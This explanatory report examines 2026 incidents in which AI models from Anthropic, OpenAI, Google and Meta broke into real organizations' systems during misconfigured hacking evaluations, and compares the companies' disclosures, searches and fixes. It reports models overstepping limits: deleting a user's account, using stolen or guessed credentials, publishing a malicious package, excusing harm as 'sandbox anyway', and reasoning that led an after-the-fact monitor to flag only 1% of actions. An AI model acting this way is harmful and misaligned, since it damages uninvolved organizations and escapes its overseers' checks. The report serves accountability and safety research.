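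The prompt's false statement that there was no internet access never explained Opus 4.7's behavior very well. By Anthropic's own July account, the model had recognized that its target was real. Its mistake was about permission, which the false statement does not obviously explain.

Anthropic began to change its position on 31 August, when it published a post on security improvements. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and also to two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The September report set out the evidence for these problems and renamed them biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

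Anthropic also withdrew what it had said about Claude's beliefs. "In retrospect, we should have avoided making such strong claims," it wrote. It explained that it had relied only on Claude's stated beliefs and had hurried its disclosure. It had since rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that Claude's reasoning leaned towards the simulation theory despite considerable evidence against it.

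The two faults apply to the models to different degrees. Mythos 5 showed both in their most serious form. The internal research model misread its evidence but at least looked for it. Opus 4.7 correctly judged that the company was real, so the main charge against it is that it recklessly attacked the company without checking whether it was allowed to.

Anthropic still favors an operational explanation and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It also stresses that the models kept to their assigned tasks, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. These are meaningful differences from the Hugging Face attack, where agents left notes for one another. The contrast with the Medicare breach is weaker, because OpenAI has described a single agent there that was also trying to finish an assigned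 task.

In September, Anthropic also looked for the source of the behavior in Mythos 5's training. It had trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included early forms of some tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out for the second version, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake and thinks that it probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct.

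Another possible source is that many training tasks take place on mock websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior by saying that the site was simulated. In one example, it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was in a "sandbox anyway". It was in a sandbox, but a model that gets used to this excuse may also use it on a real site. Anthropic did not find that training consistently rewarded the habit, and the habit became less common as training went on. The company has not identified a single root cause.

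### What Anthropic changed in its testing

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added more layers. A new classifier now checks for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and has had unreleased models try to break out of it, to find the weaknesses first.

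A search of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolation software. It did find various setup errors that models had used, so such errors were evidently not confined to Irregular. None had led to a compromise of outside systems.

Anthropic has resumed outside testing, under rules that apply to any organization testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment must have no outside connection except to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to escape the environment, without internet access and under close human supervision. Someone has to confirm that the challenge is solvable. During the test, a monitor given the scope of the exercise should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model exceeds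 that scope.

The prompt must also state what the model may and may not touch, and Anthropic wants this phrased as an instruction. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open. Claude was instead told roughly "You do not have internet access". If a connection is open, that statement is false, and it gives the model a reason to think that whatever it has reached cannot be the internet. This change is probably the easiest to make, and it directly addresses the confusion that Anthropic described in July.

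The solvability check is less complete because it would catch only tasks that were impossible from the start. In January, Claude made a working task impossible partway through, and the internal research model's target became unavailable when a timer ran out. In such cases, it matters more that a model has a working way to give up and is inclined to use it. Anthropic is expanding the training that rewards models for stopping when they meet a legitimate obstacle. It has also added a faulty exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

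A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic ran its existing after-the-fact monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Claude's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This complicates the rule that testers should watch the model's reasoning, although the new blocking monitors did catch the behavior reliably.

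### What others can check

Anthropic's reports are good evidence that the intrusions happened. A company has little reason to invent a deleted account or a stolen credential, and the September report made Anthropic look worse than the July report had. Irregular has separately confirmed the name clash and the open connection. Anthropic has records of what the prompts contained and the order of events, and could describe both accurately if it chose to.

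Anthropic's reports are weaker evidence about how much went wrong overall. The first search missed an incident, so a later search that finds nothing more is reassuring only to the extent that it was better designed. The reports also describe the damage mainly from transcripts of what Claude sent and received. The affected organizations, which Anthropic has not named, may know more about what they lost.

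Anthropic's judgments about alignment are even weaker. Before releasing Mythos 5, it rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models. It noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, apparently aware that those actions were wrong. Anthropic now says its checks did not warn it of misalignment this severe. The September verdicts come from the same company. It describes its ratings of the individual incidents as subjective and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about the evidence. It also relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check all of their work by hand.

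The chain of thought also has problems, although Anthropic trusts it more than most of its other evidence. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in some of its training runs. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It is unclear whether this affected any of the models in the four incidents.

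Outsiders have some evidence to examine. METR is investigating all four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers Mythos 5's conduct in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. In September, Anthropic also published the transcript of the PyPI run, which it had promised in July to release within a week. The transcript records nearly 1,900 actions by Mythos 5, so readers can judge for themselves whether its belief that it was in a simulation looks sincere.

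That is one of seven runs. In July, Anthropic said it was withholding the others to protect the affected organizations, which is a fair reason, since the transcripts record how Claude got into their systems. But the public has to rely on Anthropic's description of the Opus 4.7 case, in which Claude deleted a user's account even after identifying the company as real.

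## Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's accounts of tests run by Irregular

Anthropic published two long reports on its incidents at Irregular, and the second withdrew part of the first. Meta, Google and OpenAI have disclosed far less about theirs. OpenAI described its case in a few paragraphs of a post about two incidents, while Meta and Google sent short statements to reporters. All three companies say the models should not have been able to reach the internet, and Irregular agrees. But the three companies have released almost none of the kind of evidence that led Anthropic to change its mind, such as the models' chains of thought during the attacks.

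### OpenAI's own misconfiguration case

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in capture-the-flag exercises, and OpenAI described it in its post of 4 August. Like Claude, the models had been told that they had no internet access. In one exercise, the invented target's name happened to match the domain of a working website. The model exploited a flaw in that site, then found credentials and used them to operate it.

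OpenAI stressed that this took little skill. The flaw appeared to be basic, and the model got online without a zero-day or a sophisticated escape. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's agents got past a network control that had blocked them, and they chose the company for what they thought it stored. So OpenAI's models broke out in one incident and used an open connection in the other. The Irregular tests give little indication of how Claude, Gemini or Meta's model would have responded to a working barrier, since none of them is known to have encountered one in those tests.

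According to OpenAI, the model mistook the real site for part of the simulation. That may well be right, since a model that believes it is offline and has been told to attack a company with a certain name has some reason to attack the website it finds under that name. But Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July, even though Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized its target as real. OpenAI quoted none of its model's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether that model also recognized the site as real.

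The harm is also hard to judge. OpenAI wrote that Irregular, which had not yet finished its audit, had found no impact "beyond the affected site's own data". OpenAI did not explain what happened to that data. A model with credentials to operate a website can presumably read or change at least some of what is on it. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for the detail about the credentials.

OpenAI did not name the model or give the number of runs. In the same post, it was much more specific about the British tests, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and describing each of the model's two unsanctioned actions. One reason may be that AISI published its own report on those tests the same day.

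OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides whether to allow internet access or lower a model's safeguards. The review was also to cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a run. These are basic terms for a hacking test, and the promise to review them suggests that OpenAI and its testers had not settled all of them firmly enough beforehand. This fits with what a source told Sabin, which was that the AI companies and Irregular had different expectations of how the tests would run.

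### Meta's statement

Meta's admission followed a day later. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, published late on 5 August, quotes a statement in which Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of its models internet access. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an Associated Press story from the following day, adds that the model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta described the incident as similar to those other companies had already reported.

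Meta has disclosed little else. It did not identify the service or the flaw, or say when the intrusion happened. It also did not say what the model reached inside the service, whether the model recognized that the service was real, or what made it stop.

Meta did not name the model either. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*, reported that the company had released a new reasoning model on 9 July, with a paid tier for developers. Meta's statement does not connect Muse Spark 1.1 to the incident, though the timing makes it an obvious candidate. The model could also have been an unreleased one, since companies run these tests on those too.

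Meta's comparison with other companies is less informative than it looks because the incidents on record by 5 August ranged from OpenAI's model exploiting a basic flaw in one website to Claude Mythos 5 publishing malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems. OpenAI's case at Irregular, made public on 4 August, seems the closest match, since that model also exploited a vulnerability after getting online through a setup error. An Irregular spokesperson told the Associated Press that Meta's case involved the test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed. This helps explain how Meta's model got online, but not how far it went afterwards.

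The press did not always distinguish between the two kinds of incident. ABC News reported that Meta's model had accessed the internet "on its own", and that OpenAI and Anthropic had described models going beyond their instructions to get online. The phrase is accurate in that nobody had told Meta's model to go online, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model had broken out, which Meta's statement does not suggest.

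Meta said it was investigating and would publish a report when it finished. Four months later, Meta does not appear to have published one. Until it does, its case is good evidence that a break-in happened and that the open connection was a mistake, but almost no evidence about whether the model behaved acceptably once online.

### Google's three break-ins

Google confirmed its case in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. In May, Gemini was working on a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. As Sabin recounts from the *Journal*'s report, Gemini got into one real company's protected system by guessing passwords until one worked. In the other two cases, it used credentials it found in a public code repository, where developers sometimes leave passwords by accident. This was still unauthorized access, because leaving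 a password exposed does not give anyone permission to log in.

The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Google called the episode "mistaken identity". According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Gemini guessed the password of the company with the shared name. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports instead that Gemini was pursuing that company when it searched public repositories and found credentials for two of the companies it entered. In either version, the shared name does not by itself explain why Gemini also entered two other companies. It may have taken the exposed credentials for clues planted by the exercise's designers, a reasonable guess in a puzzle of this kind, but Google does not seem to have explained this.

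Google's account comes mainly from Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering. Deccan Chronicle's *Google's Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026) carries her statement to the news agency AFP. She said that Gemini had "found public information online and guessed credentials" to enter sites that it mistook for part of the exercise, and that it had stopped all three times. The phrase "found public information online" is a mild description if that information included working credentials for two companies' systems.

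The second statement matters more because Google's defense of Gemini depends on it. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge and the *Journal*, reports Google's explanation that Gemini stopped once it realized it had guessed its way into a real company. Google concluded that Gemini had "acted appropriately" and that the episode was not misalignment. Critics dispute this.

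Kerns writes that Gemini apparently determined that it had accessed the wrong systems, but this does not establish why it stopped. It might have left because it had no permission to be there, or because the flag was not there. Its actions would look the same in either case, but if it was only looking for the flag, it might have stayed had the system seemed useful. Gemini's written reasoning would help distinguish the two motives, but Google has not released any of it.

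If Google's account is right, Gemini behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after identifying it as real. Anthropic made a similar point in July about its internal research model, which stopped in one case, but Anthropic's later experiments suggested that the model may have stopped by luck. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, which is more encouraging, but it has not described any comparable experiments. It also has not disclosed how many other runs reached the internet or how long Gemini took to recognize its mistake.

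According to Kerns, Gemini apparently retrieved no information from the three companies, and TechSpot reports that Google said no damage was done. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

Adkins told The Verge that Google had notified the three companies, and said its security team had long reported flaws in other people's software, "even if it's as simple as a weak password". This makes the notices sound like routine bug reports, although a researcher who reports a weak password has usually not had a program use it to gain access first.

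Adkins also called Irregular, which runs tests, Google's "training partner". This was probably loose wording, since Adkins described the exercise as "a standard evaluation". If Google did use the results to train Gemini, the training might have rewarded a successful break-in, as OpenAI's training rewarded cheating.

### How one setup error reached four companies

Irregular, which is based in San Francisco, supplies both the hacking exercises and the mock networks they run on. If Irregular leaves a network connection open, it stays open whether the model being tested is Claude or Gemini. OpenAI wrote that the related incidents at other companies came from the same testing environment. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta involved "the exact same evaluation-environment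 issue". In September, Irregular confirmed to Sabin that Gemini's case involved the same issue.

The fault may have gone unnoticed for about six months. Irregular notified the companies in late July, but Claude's earliest known intrusion in Irregular's tests happened in January. If that intrusion had the same cause, the connection was open that whole time, while several companies tested their most capable models.

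In some cases, the choice of name was a second mistake. An invented company can safely share a real company's name inside a sealed network, because the model cannot reach the real one. Designers can also use web addresses ending in ".test", which the internet's naming system reserves so that nobody can register them, although these addresses make an exercise less realistic. Better names would have helped with only some of the incidents, since neither Claude's PyPI attack nor its January intrusion began with a name clash.

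Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that an invented name matched a real one. They may have used the same exercise, and their models may have attacked the same real company, but none of the three has named the company. Adding up the victims that each AI company has reported could therefore overstate the number of organizations affected.

The four developers' models were tested in a shared environment, and at least one model from each developer broke into a system. This is some evidence that the behavior is not specific to one company's training. The cases can't show which models were more likely to do it, because only Anthropic has published how many runs it searched. Without that number, readers can't distinguish a model that broke in once in ten runs from one that did so once in ten thousand.

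### Irregular's statements and remedies

On 7 August, Martin asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. The spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the company could not "go into further details". They also said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant setup errors or undisclosed break-ins.

Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular then told Sabin that it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July, so it already knew about Google when it declined to answer Martin. It may have owed its client confidentiality, and a supplier would normally leave such an announcement to the customer. But the public had to wait for the *Journal* to report the case, and Irregular's wording still leaves unclear how many companies it contacted.

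Irregular's spokesperson also said that the incidents involved no escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and no "sophisticated cyber action". Martin noted that this conflicts with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" Mythos 5 went to in its attack through PyPI. The two descriptions are compatible if "sophisticated" refers only to hacking technique. Signing up for an email service and publishing a package are not technically difficult, but Claude's persistence in doing so was one of the things that most worried Anthropic.

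By 4 August, Irregular had paused the evaluations and begun repairs. It told OpenAI that none of the issues it had identified were still active and that it had added safeguards to the environment. In September, it said that "all known issues on our end" had been resolved weeks earlier. The phrase "on our end" suggests that its clients may also have had problems to fix. Anthropic had at least one, since it blamed its own evaluation software for the failed abort command in January.

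OpenAI and Google both mentioned Irregular's changes without describing them. AISI gave more detail about its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of test design, all of which the institute completed before resuming its highest-risk evaluations. Some of the pressure on Irregular to do the same will come from its clients. Anthropic, for example, now requires outside testers of its unreleased models to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is closed.

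In August, Irregular also promised a white paper on containment and on running cyber evaluations securely. OpenAI said it would take part so that other testers could use the findings. The paper does not appear to have been published by early December. It could be useful to companies other than Irregular, because Anthropic also found setup errors when it searched its own internal tests.

Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences, and whether any affected organization was considering legal action. None responded.

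### How much each company disclosed

The table covers only the incidents in Irregular's exercises, so it leaves out OpenAI's much fuller report on Hugging Face.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the account | Two long reports | Part of one post | Statements to reporters | Statement to reporters |
| Model | Three named, one internal research model | Not named | Gemini, version not given | Not named |
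| Runs involved | Seven | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Harm reported | Deleted account, copied personal data, stolen credentials, malicious package | Nothing found beyond the site's own data | None, according to Google | Not described |
| Transcripts released | One of seven | None known | None known | None known |
| Outside review | METR, on all four incidents | None mentioned in its post | None mentioned in its statements | None mentioned; own report promised |

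Claude looks the worst of the four on this evidence, and it may have been, but part of the difference comes from how much Anthropic has published. Anthropic's first report left out the worst of what Opus 4.7 did. If it had published nothing more, that incident would look much like OpenAI's, with a confusion over names, some credentials and access to one organization's data. OpenAI, Google and Meta have given less detail than Anthropic did in July, so their silence about deleted accounts or copied data is not evidence that nothing of the kind happened.

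Disclosure can vary as much within a company as between companies. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack gives even the size of the files its agents copied, which is more detail than OpenAI gave about the Irregular test. The Hugging Face attack was far larger, and Hugging Face had announced it first and was carrying out its own investigation. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular has named the owner of the website in the Irregular test, so OpenAI had no comparable public account to answer.

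Google had the highest threshold for public disclosure. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure, and Bot Mutiny says this was because Google did not consider them misalignment. Disclosure then depends on a judgment the company makes privately and early. Anthropic made a similar judgment in July but published its incidents anyway, and it reversed that judgment six weeks later.

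## How the incidents were found and how long notification took

Hugging Face is the only organization known to have caught one of these break-ins by itself. The AI companies learned of the others weeks or months afterwards, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led to most of those discoveries. It prompted Anthropic to run the search that exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that it also began because of the Hugging Face incident.

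### How a company searches its old transcripts

The transcript of a long run can contain thousands of commands and results, and a large AI company may have hundreds of millions of transcripts. People can read only a tiny fraction of them, so Anthropic and OpenAI used a series of filters, starting with quick, crude ones.

Staff first decide which transcripts to search, and a program then scans them for signs of internet access. Anthropic looked for signs such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Private networks normally use reserved ranges of IP addresses, so an address outside those ranges suggests contact with the internet. Many matches are false alarms, because a model may mention a website without visiting it, or try to visit it and get an error.

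A language model then reviews the flagged transcripts to assess what happened in each. In the exercise with the invented delivery firm, the firm's web address would appear in almost every run, so the model would have to determine whether the replies came from the simulated website or a real company's server. Finally, people check the remaining cases, find out who owns the affected system and contact the owner.

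### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic had AI agents do the searching, and in two days they found three incidents, spread over six runs. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These included the January break-in, which was found when Anthropic prepared for METR's review.

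Anthropic then widened the search, putting about 481 million transcripts through the first filter, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, from training, and from subagents (extra instances of a model that handle part of a task). The filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

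Finding the known incidents again is a useful but easy test of the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The reviewing model may be a weak point, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's existing after-the-fact monitor. That monitor flagged the internal research model's run, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. The commands and their results did not trigger it. A reviewer with the same weakness could miss a run in which the model never noticed the harm.

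### OpenAI's review, and what is known of Google and Meta

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. It is still working back through its records month by month, and Kwon told the Australian committee that the review would go back to November 2025, as Pearlman reported. The records total about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes.

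OpenAI's method resembles Anthropic's but has more stages. According to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI starts with a broad search, narrows the results through three rounds of AI review, and has human investigators look at each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 high-end AI chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI is looking for models that accessed and changed websites, or that did something with passwords or other credentials. These criteria would catch a model that logged in with somebody's password even if its reasoning made this sound harmless.

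By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations. It sends a notice when a model bypassed an organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its services, and it counts agents posting spam on other people's websites among these cases. Anthropic has reported break-ins at only a handful of organizations, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. After its second search, Anthropic reported only whether it had found anything as serious as the four known incidents, while OpenAI's notices also cover doubtful cases. OpenAI's web-connected training runs also created more opportunities for incidents.

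A month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to find more cases. The company had said the review could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

Google and Meta do not appear to have described a comparable search. Both learned of their cases from a supplier, Irregular. If neither company has looked beyond Irregular's tests, Google's total of three victims and Meta's total of one include only the victims Irregular found.

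### Why one run in 23,500 is not the odds of an attack

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies to have published both a number of break-ins and the number of runs it searched for them. It found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500 (0.004%). This rate does not measure the chance that Claude will attack a real system if someone leaves the internet connected.

Claude could have had internet access in 141,006 runs. The rate of break-ins is hard to estimate mainly because Anthropic has not said how many of those runs actually had a working connection, or in how many Claude noticed it. As a hypothetical example, six break-ins would be a rate of about 0.6% if 1,000 runs had a connection, and 6% if only 100 did.

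The count of six is also a minimum, because it would leave out any run in which Claude attacked a real system but failed to get in. The January run brings the known total to seven, but dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong because that run came from transcripts the first search had missed, and Anthropic has not said how many of those there were. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts in the second search gives about one in 69 million, which is even less informative because that search included many tasks that gave Claude no reason to attack anything.

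The runs are not independent either. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise by the same model, Opus 4.7, and all four attacked the same company. Repeating that exercise 100 more times might have produced dozens more break-ins, and without it there would have been only two. The evidence is therefore closer to three unlucky exercises than to six independent incidents. The break-in rate for Opus 4.7 on that exercise would be more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how many times Anthropic ran the exercise.

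For these reasons, the figure can't be used to compare companies or predict what will happen in the next misconfigured test. It does show that break-ins were rare among all the runs Anthropic searched in July, which helps explain why nobody found them by reading a sample.

### Who noticed, and when

The Medicare and Hugging Face dates below are the most precise because documents from both sides are public.

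| Incident | Intrusion | Developer learned of it | Affected party told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, but already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: New South Wales bushfire data | June | 29 September | About 1 October | 2 October |
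| OpenAI: Irregular test | Not given | 29 July, from Irregular | Not known | 4 August |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Date not given | 9 September |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | Date not given | 18 September |
| Meta: third-party service | Not given | By end of July, from Irregular | Not known | 5 August |

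Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to discover its intrusions but much faster to report the first three to the affected organizations. The earliest of those three went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened, and the January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach within 54 days. Anthropic contacted the affected organizations three days after finding its first three incidents, while OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia.

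In July, Anthropic said its incidents differed from OpenAI's partly in how they were found, because it had searched for them proactively and no victim had complained. That was a fair contrast with the Hugging Face case but not with the Medicare case, which OpenAI also found by searching old records before the victim knew about it.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving identity systems, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alert may have been about other OpenAI agents that were breaking back into the company's package server that day. OpenAI had earlier chances to act, as the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates. METR (2026) investigated the Hugging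 Face attack independently, but its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, so its review does not settle how well the company handled the warnings.

Few of the other victims seem to have noticed anything. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected Claude's activity. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Claude's malicious package as malware, but Anthropic still had to tell PyPI where it had come from. It is not public whether the companies that Gemini entered, or the service that Meta's model entered, noticed anything. Some intrusions may have gone unnoticed partly because an intruder who logs in with a valid password can look much like an ordinary user.

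The developers were better placed to notice the incidents because they had a record of every command. Anthropic conceded in July that monitoring its evaluations in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Its later tests show that it can't simply turn on the classifiers that keep its public models from being used for hacking. Those classifiers would have stopped the first three incidents, but they also block the exercise itself, because the prompt asks for an attack.

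A different safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the safeguard had instructions to allow. A monitor needs information about which machines belong to the test to tell a real break-in from a simulated one.

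### The Medicare email and its route to the prime minister

Services Australia received the email 83 days after the intrusion. Novaknown counts 84 days because it uses the date of the breach in American time and the date of the email in Australian time.

The email reached the agency's inbox for public security tips at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday, 10 September. According to Information Age, the cybersecurity team found it the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily inbox check. On Monday, staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's head of information security gave other technology executives an initial warning. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, but the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived, and the public heard five days later.

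Services Australia is responsible for some of those nine days, since it should check an inbox for security warnings promptly, whoever writes to it. But OpenAI chose to write to that inbox, and it was responsible for far more of the delay. Services Australia did not know about the flaw in its server until 29 days after OpenAI did. During that time the agency could not fix it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it to get in.

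### The companies' reasons and the complaints

The size of OpenAI's records, which the company has pointed to, may well explain why it took until August to find the Medicare breach, but it does not explain the 29-day delay that followed. Kwon said the company wanted more facts before speaking to those affected. Checking is reasonable, but the New South Wales case shows that it can be quick. OpenAI found that access on 29 September and told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review, as Bot Mutiny reported. By then Albanese had publicly complained about the Medicare delay. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) quotes OpenAI's initial reply, which said that it had notified the organizations and was providing technical information. The quoted reply did not address the delay.

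The way OpenAI classified incidents may also have affected notification. In September the company said it had handled the Hugging Face attack through its conventional process for security incidents and disclosed it the next day. It had treated its agents' posts on the German wiki as another example of a kind of misalignment it had already documented in research, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI has not clearly said that it put the Medicare breach in the second category. But in late August, two weeks after learning of the breach, it wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Although the distinction may help a research team, the owner of a vulnerable server needs to know about the flaw in either case.

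Kwon has since promised immediate notification and regular updates. At the same hearing, Anthropic's Dave Orr said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman read as an apparent dig at OpenAI. Anthropic's first three incidents support his claim. The January incident can't be checked against it, because Anthropic says it has told everyone affected but has not said when.

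Google's critics object mainly to its public silence. TechSpot wrote in its headline that Google had "kept it quiet for months". Google confirmed the break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular warned it, though by then they were about four months old. If Google notified the three companies in early August, it treated them better than OpenAI treated Services Australia, but outsiders can't tell without a notification date.

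Anthropic publicly disclosed its incidents in July, within a week of finding them. It later acknowledged that hurrying had made its search and analysis less thorough.

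## Experiments on whether Claude believed its targets were simulated

In July, Anthropic based its defense of Claude on the model's stated belief that everything it found was part of the exercise. But a model can write that its target is simulated without acting on that belief. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), therefore tested whether changing what the models saw changed their actions.

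Whether a model believed its targets were simulated was in question only for Mythos 5 and the internal research model, which both wrote that they were on a simulated internet.

### One replay, step by step

The main method, resampling, restarts a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing it, to see how often the model acts the same way. One experiment began at action 67 of Mythos 5's PyPI run, just before the model committed to uploading a malicious package. The researchers kept the earlier transcript and either changed the latest command output or inserted a new one. They added details typical of a live website, such as genuine certificate information, to one version and fake-looking details to another, and left a third unedited.

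Mythos 5 then continued from each version for five turns. Another Claude model wrote the replies to its commands, so nothing it did reached a real system. The researchers repeated this many times because a model's output varies between attempts. A language model graded each replay on whether Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that the target might be real, and whether it acted outside the test environment.

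Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a real target in about 11% of replays of the unedited version and 88% of replays with the genuine-looking details. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with either version. When the researchers ran the same test from action 58, before Mythos 5 had done anything harmful, that rate was 74 to 89%, with no clear link to the evidence. In one replay, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

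This is the most direct evidence against the July explanation. If believing that its targets were simulated had allowed Mythos 5 to act, weakening that belief should have held it back. But another result from the same replays makes the finding less clear. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 10% of the unedited replays and 17% of those with signs of a real system. Anthropic interprets the rise as awareness that failed to deter the model. The error bars overlap, though, and 17% is low. The edits made Mythos 5 far more likely to mention that a website might be real, but they may have barely changed its view of the harm, which would make it less surprising that it carried on.

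### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. Anthropic showed each command output from the PyPI run, on its own, to separate instances of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real for only three of its actions (about 1%). It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and didn't address whether it was real for the other 27%.

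Bias does not account for all of that very wide gap. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while Mythos 5 was working on a task and did not have to comment on its surroundings. The separate instances also had not seen the prompt, which falsely stated that there was no internet access. A model that trusts the prompt has some reason to think a genuine-looking certificate is a good imitation. A fairer comparison would have used instances that had seen the prompt but none of the later actions, but Anthropic does not report one.

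The timing of Mythos 5's doubts is harder to excuse. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. The figure stayed around 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when Mythos 5 published the package at around action 1,400. The model therefore acknowledged the risk far less often when it carried out the plan than when it adopted it, although by then it had seen far more of the real internet.

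Part of this decline could come from compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of the transcript with a summary when a run gets too long for a model to process at once. If the summary omits a doubt, the model may lose it. Mythos 5's acknowledgements fell to near zero after the first compaction and jumped back to about 40% after the second. But the steepest drop came more than 600 actions before the first compaction, so compaction can't explain that drop.

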